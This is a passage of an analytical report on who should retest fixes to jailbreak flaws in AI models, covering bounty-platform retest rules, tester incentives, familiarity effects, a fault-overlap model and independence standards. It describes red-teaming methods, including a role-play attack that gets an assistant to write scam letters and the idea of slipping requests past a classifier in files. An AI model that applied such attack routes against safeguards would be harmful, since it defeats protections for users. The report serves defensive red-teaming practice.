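According to Intigriti's *Retesting submissions*, only the hacker who submitted a flaw receives the request to retest it. The request includes the fee and a deadline, and the hacker can decline. A hacker who accepts must repeat the original demonstration and send screenshots or files as proof. Bypasses are out of scope, and a hacker who finds one reports it as a new submission. A company could therefore close the original report as fixed even if the same hacker has reported a way round the fix.

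On HackerOne, the company can invite the finder to retest a fix, but other hackers can claim some retests. In public programmes, those hackers must have already submitted at least one valid report to that company. HackerOne's *Retesting* promises payment whether the retester reports the flaw fixed or still present, provided the company accepts that the retest took place. If the company rejects the retest, it must explain why and can request another. The company therefore makes the final decision, using the finder's evidence. HackerOne's *Stay Ahead of Threats With Hacker-Powered Retesting* advertises retests by the hackers "most familiar with your program", but this is marketing and doesn't test whether familiarity helps.

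Bugcrowd's *Submission Retesting* comes closest to rewarding a thorough check. It calls researchers "uniquely positioned" to retest and encourages them to repeat the original steps, then try to work around the patch for further rewards where the company's programme allows it. But Bugcrowd says only that it allocates retests to researchers, so the finder may not get the job.

Penetration tests, in which a company hires testers to attack its systems for a fixed period, work differently. According to HackerOne's *Retesting Pentests*, the original reporter responds to retest requests, and customers can request unlimited free retests within 30 or 90 days, depending on their plan. This encourages companies to check their fixes early and often, but gives the tester no obvious reason to spend a day looking for a way around the fix.

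### What the checker stands to gain

Suppose a retest pays $50 and a new bypass pays $2,000. A bounty hunter with a 10% chance of finding a bypass in a day's work would earn an extra $200 a day on average by looking for one. A salaried tester earns the same whether or not he looks, so he needs some other reason to do it.

| Who checks the fix | Financial interest in the result | Probable effect on the check |
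|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunter on a flat fee, with no reward for bypasses | None | An honest replay and little else |
| Bounty hunter who can earn more for a bypass | Gains if the fix fails | A serious attempt to break it |
| Salaried tester | None directly, but colleagues may be waiting to launch | Some pressure to close the ticket |
| Contractor hoping for more work | Depends on what the client values | Leniency or extra effort |
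| Government institute | None, but developers grant access voluntarily | Freer to report failure, within limits |

A finder's incentives can vary with the client. Mara works for a contractor, and a client who wants to launch on Friday may not welcome a second report from her. But after a recent embarrassing jailbreak, another client may choose a contractor because it finds ways around fixes. The developer can make an honest check easier by agreeing the retest fee in advance and paying it whatever the result.

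Paying extra for bypasses can also tempt bounty hunters to withhold findings. Stone notes that most researchers find more than one vulnerability at the same time. A hunter who knows two ways past a safeguard could report one, wait for the fix, and then collect a second reward for the other. The engineers would have built their fix without an example that might have shown them the real cause. Developers can reduce this temptation by paying enough for variants in the original report that withholding one isn't worth the risk of another hunter reporting it first.

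### Finders who won't accept a good fix

Some developers may worry about the opposite problem. If Mara rated her finding critical and the developer downgraded it to medium, she might use the retest to continue the argument. She might treat every odd answer from the assistant as proof that she had been right, and the engineers could never close the finding.

Finders and developers sometimes disagree about severity. In one campaign for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI hired 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 110 submissions that they believed showed unsafe behaviour and another 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing. According to OpenAI, only 16 of the 179 exceeded its thresholds for biological risk. It either fixed each of those or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The testers may have been too quick to see danger, or OpenAI may have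 set its thresholds high. But the testers also reported in 25 submissions that the model was too cautious, so they weren't simply trying to make it look dangerous.

The developer can let Mara retest the fix without letting her set the severity. At GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, staff calculate the severity of each HackerOne report. GitLab approves rewards according to that severity, and after 30 days it may pay an approved reward before anyone confirms the fix. A finder who has already been paid has no financial reason to prolong the argument, though she may still do so out of pride.

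A stubborn finder's claims are also fairly easy to check. If Mara says the fix has failed, she has to produce a conversation in which it fails, and anyone with access to the assistant can run that conversation. If she is merely annoyed, she won't have one. A lenient checker who passes a bad fix leaves no such conversation to examine, and the developer may not learn of the mistake until an attacker finds it. Mara's bias could delay a launch while engineers look into trivial complaints, but that is usually less harmful than releasing an assistant with a safeguard that doesn't work.

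It helps to agree before the retest on what counts as a failed fix. Mara's record defines a successful attack as one that produces a letter a fraudster could send as it stands, so half a letter doesn't fail the fix, however much it bothers her. If she produces a complete letter by a new route, the developer has a problem whatever her motives are.

Finders can also praise the safeguards they test. UK AISI praised OpenAI's after months of breaking them. FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, but OpenAI reports that FAR.AI still concluded the product appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI published the praise in both cases, and it had less reason to publish a finder's complaints.

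Mara also doesn't have to agree that one success in 20 runs is acceptable. She reports the result and shows the letter, and whoever has authority over the release decides whether to accept that rate.

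## How familiarity and shared blind spots weaken a check

Mara can be skilled and honest and still pass a bad fix. Suppose she spends a day attacking the new classifier and never gets a scam letter. The fix may be sound, or she may have tried only the kinds of attack she always uses when another kind would have worked at once.

Familiarity can weaken a tester's check of a fix to her own finding in four ways. She may repeat the kinds of attack she usually uses. She may anchor on the example in the report and try only small variations on it. She may come to see the assistant as its engineers do and overlook what they overlook. She may also feel pressure from people she likes, or from people who decide on her next contract, to pass the fix.

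Replacing Mara doesn't remove all four problems. A new checker brings different habits, but he can anchor on the same example if he reads her report first. If he works for the developer, he may feel more pressure to pass the fix than she does, because he has no reputation yet to protect him.

### Habits of attack

Testers are better at some attacks than others. Mara specialises in long conversations and rarely thinks of hiding a request in an image or a file. If she overlooked such attacks in the first test, she will probably overlook them again in the retest.

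Some of these habits come from a tester's training. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of attacks. Their disciplinary backgrounds shaped whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as classification. A tester who thinks in categories may check every known type of fraud carefully but never look for new ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's composition can significantly change its results, including which risks it covers.

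Neither source measures how far one person's habits persist from a first test to a retest. But if training shapes habits, two testers who took the same courses and read the same papers may share many habits, and so may an automated attacker and a safeguard built on the same model.

### Anchoring on the reported example

A checker who starts from Mara's nine-turn conversation may try thirty new stories, frauds and languages and still have tested nothing except role-play.

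The nearest experimental evidence comes from AI agents rather than people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises run for human testers and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. To vary only the instructions, they had the same automated attacker follow each set, write 100 attacks and refine them against each of five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

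Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included an explicit definition of the harm. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. These patterns held when the researchers used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

This result may not justify showing the checker Mara's example, because a success rate measures how many attacks work, not how varied they are. An attacker that found thirty working versions of the same role-play would score very well despite having anchored. The researchers also didn't vary the examples independently. Some of the five original instructions had examples and others didn't, so another difference between them may explain part of the effect. Language models are also notoriously sensitive to wording, perhaps more so than people.

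The experiment is better evidence that whoever writes the checker's instructions partly decides what the checker can find. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. That is another reason for Mara not to record her finding simply as a "role-play flaw".

### Seeing the system as its engineers do

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the other two problems. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. The group included in-house testers, engineers who doubled as testers, two testers from outsourcing firms, five university researchers and a product manager. Eleven said red teaming starts after the software has been built, and four mentioned cases where it came just before release. Several both attacked a system and advised on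 how to fix it.

One of the university researchers said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults that follow from the training method. He said they fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. Ren and colleagues connect this with in-house testers' frequent contact with the people who build the defences, who often also trained the model.

This is compatible with the evidence from MELON, the defence that an automated search beat more often when it had full knowledge of the design. Knowing how a defence works helps a tester break it, but can also keep her attention on it. If Mara knows that the new classifier reads the whole conversation, she may spend two days looking for a conversation that it misjudges. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier might upload a file on the first morning and discover that the classifier never reads files.

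A second participant, an outside expert who tested a chatbot for a government project, said his manager told the testers to use their imaginations and skip attacks that people had already documented online, because "the engineers would have fixed it already". The manager sensibly wanted new findings, but he assumed that the engineers had fixed the known attacks, which is what a retest is supposed to establish. If every tester follows such an order, a failed fix for a well-known attack can survive repeated rounds of testing, even though a published attack is the first thing an unskilled attacker will try.

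Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for such orders. Defenders often see the list of attack types before the test and strengthen the system against them. Testers then get fewer results from known attacks, so managers push them to look for new ones rather than work through known weaknesses thoroughly. A team can therefore know a great deal about past flaws and deliberately not use that knowledge.

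### Pressure to pass the fix

The two outsourced testers described pressure to let the defenders (the blue team) win. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that a blue team win would avoid a lot of trouble later. In one government project, the pressure was greater because six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

The other outsourced tester worked on weather-prediction software. His team found that it could pause the sensors that fed the AI system. At first the leadership enjoyed the team's work and even considered using its invented weather disasters to promote the product, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

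In that case, the pressure grew when the testers found something that nobody could easily fix. A verifier is likely to face the same pattern. If Mara reports that a simple fix has failed, nobody minds, because the engineers can quickly correct it. But if the only remedy is to redesign the product, everyone around her has a reason to hope that she finds nothing. She can make that more likely without lying, by testing a little less hard.

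Long acquaintance probably makes this worse. After two years of weekly meetings, Mara knows which engineer stayed up all night to finish the classifier. But the outsourced testers described pressure from managers and clients who wanted a good result, and a newcomer would have felt that too.

These interviews show that such things happen, but not how often. The remark about the defence trap and the account of the order to skip documented attacks each came from one person. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and asked the early ones to suggest others, which may have brought in people with similar complaints. The participants' average age was 26. Of the 13 who gave a team size, ten worked in teams of ten or fewer. All the participants worked in China, and testers elsewhere may face different pressures.

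For the question of continuity, the study's main limitation is its participants' short careers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody had more than four years. Few can have tested the same product through many releases, so they could say little about how doing so affects a tester's imagination. The study also didn't compare attacks by testers who knew the defences with attacks by testers who didn't.

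### How much two checks overlap

Even without any pressure, two checks by the same person provide less assurance than they seem to. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains why for ordinary software, and its model adapts easily to red teaming.

Suppose a flaw has many variants, and let *m*(*x*) be the chance that a tester misses variant *x* in one round of testing. Some variants are harder for her to find than others, so *m*(*x*) varies, and E[*m*] is its average over all the variants. The engineers fix whatever she finds in the first round, and then someone tests again. A variant survives only if nobody finds it in either round.

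Suppose the same tester does both rounds and has probability *m*(*x*) of missing variant *x* in each, with her second try independent of her first. She misses the variant twice with probability *m*(*x*)², so the average share of variants missed in both rounds is E[*m*²]. If tester A does the first round and tester B the second, the average share is E[*m*A·*m*B].

Now suppose that half the variants use long conversations, which Mara misses only 10% of the time, and half use images or files, which she misses 90% of the time. She misses 50% on average, but two rounds would leave (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41, or 41%, not the 25% that multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 would give. Her first round removes half of the variants, but nine-tenths of those that remain use images or files, so her second round removes only another 9% of the original total.

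A tester with the opposite strengths would miss 90% of the conversation variants and 10% of the others. He is no better than Mara on average, but only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all variants would remain after both their rounds. A newcomer who misses the same share *u* of every kind of variant would leave *u*/2 after Mara's first round. That is less than the 41% that would remain if Mara did the second round herself only if *u* is below 82%.

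| Who does the second round | Share of variants this tester misses alone | Share left after Mara's first round and this one |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, repeating exactly the same attacks with the same results | 50% | 50% |
| A newcomer with Mara's habits but less skill, who misses 20% of conversation variants and 95% of the others | 57.5% | 44% |
| Mara, trying afresh | 50% | 41% |
| A newcomer who misses 80% of everything | 80% | 40% |
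| A newcomer who misses 60% of everything | 60% | 30% |
| A tester with the opposite strengths | 50% | 9% |

A second tester's skill matters less than whether he misses different variants from the first tester. In the table, a newcomer who misses four variants in five is a slightly better second checker than Mara, while another who misses fewer than three in five is a worse one because he shares her habits.

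The general formula is E[*m*A·*m*B] = E[*m*A]·E[*m*B] + Cov(*m*A, *m*B), where the covariance is positive if both testers tend to miss the same variants and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. When Mara follows herself, the covariance is the variance of her own miss rate, 0.16, which raises the joint miss rate from 25% to 41%. Pairing her with the tester who has opposite strengths gives a covariance of −0.16, which lowers the rate from 25% to 9%.

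One round by each tester also leaves no more than the average of what the two would leave if each worked alone for two rounds, because (*m*A − *m*B)² can't be negative and so E[*m*A·*m*B] is never larger than the average of E[*m*A²] and E[*m*B²]. A developer who can't tell which tester is better at repeated checks will therefore do no worse, on average, by using each for one round than by picking one at random for both.

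### A test of the model on railway software

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment with computer science students. One group learned to check the code of a railway signalling program by reading it, and another learned to test the program by running it. Each student then examined two simulated programs, each containing eight planted faults. After some exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained.

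Code checkers missed 42.6% of the faults on average, and testers missed 48.3%. From these results, the researchers calculated that two code checkers working as a pair would miss 24.4%, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The mixed pair would miss the fewest even though testing was the weaker method on its own. The two groups had trouble with different faults. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of code checkers missed.

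The figure for two code checkers suggests that simply bringing in a new person may not be enough. The two checkers were different students who had learned the same method. Together they missed 24.4% of the faults, compared with the roughly 18% expected if their misses had been unrelated. A second tester from Mara's own firm, trained by the same people, may have much the same blind spots as the first.

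The participants were students, the faults were few, and the researchers calculated the results for pairs without having pairs work together. The experiment illustrates the effect of overlap, but a red team can't use it to estimate how large that effect would be in its own work.

### What the model leaves out

The model somewhat understates Mara's ability at the retest because it assumes she is no better than she was at the start. By then she has studied the flaw and may know how the fix works. Suppose that at the retest she misses only 5% of the conversation variants and 60% of the others. The two rounds together would then miss (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6)/2, or about 27%, of all variants. To do better, a newcomer who misses the same share of both kinds would have to miss less than 55%, down from 82%.

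It also counts every variant equally. Littlewood and colleagues address this in a second version of the model by weighting each fault by how often it makes the program fail. If nine out of ten real attackers would use long conversations, the same weighting helps Mara, because she is good at finding those attacks. Two rounds by her would leave 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 9% of the weighted total. The newcomer would leave 0.18 × *u*, so he would have to miss less than half of the variants to beat her.

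Those weights won't stay fixed, however, because attackers adapt and railway faults don't. An attacker who finds that conversations no longer work may try a file. Once the developer has blocked the popular attacks, the variants that Mara tends to miss matter more.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

Researchers have measured how familiarity affects inspectors, who, like red teamers, look for an organisation's faults and sometimes return. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. A large auditing company checked the factories against codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

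Audits recorded 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5, when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to improve from one audit to the next. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send the same people back to the better factories.

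Other differences between audits mattered as much or more. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so about two courses would offset the drop associated with a returning auditor. General auditing experience also helped, even though experience of the particular factory hurt slightly. Auditors with more years at the company recorded more violations, although each extra year added less.

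Short and colleagues could not establish why returning auditors recorded fewer problems. The auditors may have looked in the same places as before, grown friendly with the managers, or even taken bribes.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found a larger effect in medical device factories, using seven years of data on inspections and later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, a statement from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The rate of later recalls was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to the same plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first.

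Inspection results also predicted future recalls less reliably as an investigator gained experience with a plant. This finding is more useful for interpreting a retest, because it suggests that a clean result from a returning inspector is weaker evidence than the same result from a new one.

The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that investigators' experience with a plant did not predict how often they gave the most serious verdict, which calls for official action. Returning investigators therefore don't seem to have become generally lenient, but they may have been strict about the wrong things. Recalls were more frequent when the same investigator made consecutive visits, but less frequent when an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between. If familiarity with a plant were harmful in itself, both kinds of return should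 have been associated with more recalls.

These are correlations, and riskier plants may have had more returning investigators. Plants that made devices needing the strictest form of approval did have more. The researchers adjusted for this, and found that the previous inspection's outcome didn't predict whether the same person would come back. The figure for third visits is also less certain than the one for second visits, because it is based on only 171 visits, compared with 1,285.

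*A Tale of Repetition* provides a third case, and a possible explanation, using records of restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. In the raw data, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. The researchers ruled out that restaurants had won the inspectors over. They attributed the gap to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit, and to restaurants learning what their usual inspector cared about and tidying up accordingly.

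The restaurants' behaviour points to a problem that Mara couldn't solve by being more careful. Engineers who have worked with her for a year know that she'll try long conversations, so they will test the new classifier on those before they send it to her. They may have no idea how it handles files. The classifier then passes because the engineers have prepared for Mara, even if she has no bias.

### Whether these results apply to red teams

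Red teaming differs from inspection in ways that could make familiarity more or less harmful. An inspector mostly compares a site with written rules, while a tester has to invent attacks, so running out of ideas probably hurts a tester more. But even a returning tester may have to look afresh at a new model, whereas a factory may hardly change between visits. Testers also usually gain standing by breaking a system, while an inspector who reports a violation may gain nothing and have to argue with the manager.

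The most important difference is that the inspection studies measure how well someone searches a whole site, which is closer to red teaming a new release than to checking one fix. Short and colleagues' sample does include follow-up audits that focus on earlier violations, but their 4% figure combines these with routine audits, so it doesn't show whether the auditor who first reported a blocked fire exit is better or worse than a colleague at judging whether the factory has cleared it.

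The causes identified in Florida seem likely to apply to red teams, because attention fades in most repetitive work and engineers learn what to expect from a regular tester. The effect sizes can't be carried over, but they allow a rough comparison with the finder's advantage. In the earlier invented example, Mara caught 90% of the incomplete fixes and a newcomer caught 50%. A 4% loss from familiarity would reduce her rate to about 86%. If her loss matched the raw gap in Florida, where repeat inspectors reported 21% fewer violations than new ones, she would still catch about 71%.

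If knowing the cause of a flaw helps a checker even half as much as the example supposes, a loss of the size seen among factory auditors wouldn't cancel that advantage in a single retest, though it could easily cancel a smaller one. The overlap model gives more reason to worry about a long series of tests by the same person, because after each round, the variants she is bad at finding make up a larger share of those that remain.

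### No direct comparison of finders with other checkers

No published study appears to compare finders with other people at checking fixes to AI models. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming (38 manual and 190 automated) and listed 13 ways their instructions differ. The list covers testers' expertise, incentives and time limits, and whether the same person attacks, judges and reports, but not whether the person testing a system had found its earlier flaws.

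The experiment could follow the one suggested earlier for returning testers and newcomers. A developer could prepare fixes for a set of reported flaws, making some of the fixes deliberately incomplete. It would then randomly assign each fix either to the tester who found the flaw or to an equally skilled tester who had the full record, with the same access and hours for both groups. The developer would count how many incomplete fixes each group caught and how many sound ones it wrongly rejected.

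A third group could start with only a one-line description of the flaw and receive the finder's example halfway through. If these testers tried a wider range of attacks than those who had the example from the beginning, that would suggest anchoring. The developer should also record which variants each person missed, because overall scores don't show how many variants two testers both missed.

The number of incomplete fixes needed depends on the size of the finder's advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 90% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 20 incomplete fixes in each group. If the true rates were 90% and 80%, it would need about 200 in each group. Few developers have that many, but they could create them by training a test model against only some variants of each flaw.

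## What independence means and what standards require

Without an experiment of that kind, organisations usually rely on the general principle that whoever checks a system should be independent of the people who built it. The principle is much older than AI and appears in standards for payment systems, government computers and company accounts. But the US National Academies call independence the "most misunderstood" feature of independent software verification. In Mara's case, the most likely misunderstanding is that being independent of the developer also requires being new to the flaw.

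### Three kinds of independence

The engineering association IEEE distinguishes three kinds of independence in its standard 1012 on software verification (2005). For technical independence, the checkers must have had no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers. For managerial independence, they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test and how, and report their results without asking the developers' permission. For financial independence, someone outside the development organisation controls their budget.

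Each kind of independence can fail without the others. Mara lacks technical independence if she scores her attacks with the developer's judge model. If that model misclassifies polite scam letters as refusals, she and the engineers will miss the same failures. She lacks managerial independence if the launch manager decides which attacks she may retest, and financial independence if the product team can stop paying her on the second day.

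IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each on all three kinds. The last column gives a rough red-team equivalent for each.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Rough equivalent in red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Full | Full | Full | A government institute with its own staff and budget |
| Modified | Full | Partial | Full | An outside firm with a protected budget that reports to the launch manager |
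| Integrated | Partial | Full | Full | An institute that works beside the engineers while they build a fix |
| Internal | Partial | Partial | Partial | The developer's own red team |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | A tester who sits with the team that builds the safeguards |

IEEE generally expects the classical form where a failure could kill people or cause very large losses. It accepts the internal form where "the benefits of preexisting staff knowledge outweigh the benefits of objectivity". The ratings come from the 2004 edition of the standard. The current edition, IEEE (2024), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.

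### Independent of the developer, but not new to the flaw

IEEE also calls technical independence a "fresh viewpoint" because it helps catch errors overlooked by people too close to the solution, meaning the developers. A checker who has attacked the same assistant for three years can therefore still have all three kinds of independence.

Being independent of the developer is different from coming fresh to the problem. Suppose a government institute finds a jailbreak in May, and the same two testers check the fix in July. They are independent, because they have their own tools, their own managers and public funding, so the developer has little influence over them. But they still have their theory of the flaw from May and will probably begin with the attacks it suggests. Suppose the developer instead gives the job to an employee from another department who has never seen the assistant. He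 has no earlier theory of the flaw, but he isn't independent, because he reports to the executive who wants to launch on Friday.

NASA treats following up on findings as part of the job of the independent verifiers who check its mission software. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has them track each issue from the day they raise it until either they or the mission project closes it. They also examine proposed corrections for side effects, including effects on hazards that the project had already resolved. At the end of a project, they record lessons in a database and keep their work for teams on later missions. The framework doesn't require the same person who found an issue to follow it up.

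NASA's software engineering handbook also offers some evidence for a fresh look. It reports that checkers found new issues in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, despite the work of the agency's best engineers. NASA credits new methods, new tools and new perspectives together, so the example doesn't show that new people made the difference. It also comes from a passage that promotes independent verification. A red team that can't replace Mara could still give her a search tool she has never used.

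### Who may retest under security standards

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) applies to companies that handle card payments. Its requirement 11.4 calls for penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. It also requires "organizational independence of the tester", though the tester may be an employee. When a test reveals exploitable weaknesses, the company must correct them, and testing is "repeated to verify the corrections". The requirement doesn't specify who repeats the testing, so the company may use the original tester or someone else.

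The same requirement obliges companies to keep test results and records of repairs for only 12 months, which is also the longest permitted gap between tests. A company that deletes its records as soon as this rule allows may have nothing to give a new tester if the annual test starts a week late.

The council's guidance adds that a penetration test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. That suspicion is useful when someone searches a whole network, but a retest of a sound fix should find nothing. A manager who judged Mara's retests by that standard would give her a reason to argue over trivial failures.

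Version 4.0.1 was still the published version in mid-2026. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the PCI Security Standards Council asked companies whether to revise that version and whether AI calls for changes to particular requirements.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is the main catalogue of safeguards for US government systems. Its control CA-8 covers penetration testing, and an enhancement to that control calls for testers "free from perceived or actual conflicts of interest" over the development, operation or management of the system. The enhancement refers to a related control, CA-2(1), under which assessors must not "assess their own work". NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 without changing CA-8.

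Mara would meet these conditions unless she had helped design the fix. Neither control prevents a tester from retesting a fix merely because she found the problem.

CA-2(1) may cause more trouble for bounty hunters because it also rules out conflicts of interest over whether a safeguard works. A hunter who earns more for a bypass than for a clean retest has such a conflict. Read strictly, the control would exclude this hunter, who has the best reason to attack the fix. The developer could address the conflict by having someone else reproduce any bypass the hunter reports.

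NIST also lets small organisations that can't find an independent assessor use an insider, if independent experts then review the results for accuracy and completeness. For a retest, Mara could run the attacks, and someone from another team could then read the transcripts and look for kinds of attack she hadn't tried. This costs less than a second full test, but the reviewer still has to think of what is missing.

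NIST's older guide to security testing, SP 800-115 (2008), deals with retests more directly. It advises organisations to verify repairs by retesting the system and by auditing the changes, and it allows either their own security staff or an outside team to do the audit. It also says that testers can verify a repair only if they repeat the original test exactly. For an AI model, this amounts to a replay, which is the weakest test of a fix.

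### Auditors who follow up their own findings

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine but report separately from the managers they examine. After auditors report a problem, Standard 15.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) says they "must confirm that management has implemented" the recommended remedy or management's own plan. They ask about progress, do follow-up assessments according to risk and record each action's status. If managers miss a deadline without making progress, the auditors must obtain an explanation, and the chief audit executive decides whether senior management has accepted too much risk.

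Of these standards, this is the closest to a rule that finders should check fixes, but it applies to the audit department rather than to the individual auditor who found the problem, who may have moved on. The standards also expect auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to reach the same conclusions, which makes it easier to hand the follow-up to a colleague. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, advises audit teams to agree in advance who may clear an action and whether a second person should review that decision.

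The requirement is also narrow. It covers only whether managers have implemented a remedy, which is like confirming that the engineers have switched on the new classifier. Only the accompanying guidance addresses whether the remedy solved the problem, and it suggests follow-up assessments for selected actions, depending on the risk. A red team that copied only the mandatory part could close Mara's finding without retesting the assistant.

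Auditors often recommend the remedy too, so they may be confirming that managers followed the auditors' own advice. The profession tolerates this as long as managers remain responsible for the decision. Mara would be in a similar position if she advised on the classifier, but with less protection, because a classifier built exactly as she advised can still let attacks through.

### AI rules cover independence but not the finder

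Measure 1.3 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts "who did not serve as front-line developers" of the system. It also suggests consulting outside specialists, users and affected communities where the organisation's risk tolerance requires it. Mara qualifies as an assessor both when she first attacks the assistant and when she returns to check the fix, and a colleague who had never seen the assistant would also qualify.

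The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Developers that sign the code agree to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. Exceptions apply if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Both the code and Measure 1.3 deal only with the assessor's independence from the developer or the development team, not with whether the finder should verify a fix.

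The code's exception for similar models could matter more to continuity than any staffing rule. A developer may argue that a new version is so similar to the last that it needs no outside evaluation. Then no outside tester, returning or new, examines it, and a regression could go unnoticed unless the developer's own tests catch it.

The report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also doesn't discuss who should retest a fix. The Forum says assessors who repeat a developer's tests must be independent of the development process, and it values outsiders with their own methods for their "fresh perspective". It also suggests giving attackers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't duplicate work. This saves time in a first search, but it could leave failed fixes untested, as could the instruction to skip documented attacks that Ren and colleagues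 describe.

### Rules that make testers change

Some professions require new people at fixed intervals. Their rules differ mainly in how much of a departing person's knowledge they preserve.

| Rule | Who has to change | Limit | What can stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit partner rotation | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit | Five years | The audit firm, its files and most of the team |
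| EU audit partner rotation | The key audit partners | Seven years | The audit firm, its files and most of the team |
| EU audit firm rotation | The whole firm | Ten years, which countries may extend to 20 after a public tender or 24 with joint auditors | The client's records and a handover from the old firm |
| EU financial-sector testing (DORA, Article 26) | Internal testers | At most two tests in a row before an external one | The institution's staff and records |
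| US nuclear resident inspectors | The inspector based at a plant | Normally seven years | The agency's files and any other inspector based there |

The US partner rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A lead or reviewing partner who reaches the limit cannot work on that client's audits for five years. In 2011, the American audit regulator considered making whole firms rotate, but it met strong opposition and dropped the idea.

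The EU adopted rotation of both partners and firms in a 2014 regulation covering listed companies, banks and insurers. After rotating off, partners must stay away for three years and firms for four. The regulation also requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff person by person, so that the whole team doesn't change at once. When a new firm takes over, the old one has to give it access to relevant information. A developer could easily copy these last two provisions, which would protect it from much of the loss that follows when several testers leave together.

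DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires certain financial institutions to undergo simulated attacks based on intelligence about real attackers, normally at least every three years. The largest banks must always use external testers. Other institutions may use their own but must bring in external testers for every third test, so on the normal schedule their external tests could be nine years apart. Article 26 doesn't require a different outside firm each time, so the same firm could return after nine years with a few old files and none of the original staff.

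The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants so that they get to know the equipment and the people who run it. It limits how long they stay because that familiarity can make them less objective. The medical device study found more recalls after one or two repeat visits, a far shorter period than the Commission allows, but a resident inspector's daily work is quite different from an occasional inspection.

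None of these limits transfers directly to red teams, because AI developers release products much more often than companies publish annual accounts. In the five years an audit partner takes to complete five annual audits, a tester whose client releases four models a year would work on 20 releases. If familiarity grows with each round of testing, a developer should count releases rather than years, and a tester would reach a limit of five releases in little more than a year.

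### What happened when auditors rotated

Auditing is the best place to look for the effects of compulsory rotation, because regulators have imposed it on thousands of companies. Researchers can't see most of the errors that auditors miss, so they use indirect measures, such as later corrections to the accounts or signs that managers have manipulated reported profits.

Changing the whole firm has clear drawbacks at the start. Italy made listed companies change audit firms every nine years long before the EU rule. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new firms there worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year, although they charged about 16% less to win the client. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. The quality of the audited profits was lower in a firm's first three years than later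 in its term.

An American study supports the same conclusion. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no increase when the relationship was long. This is weaker evidence about rotation than the Italian results, because American companies choose when to change audit firms and the Italian companies could not. A company with something to hide may be more likely to change auditors, or to lose them.

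For a red team, the extra hours matter more if changes are frequent. If a firm stays for nine years, 17% more work in the first year adds about 2% to the total. A developer that hired a new firm for every release would need the full 17% more work each time, and its testers would always be still learning the system.

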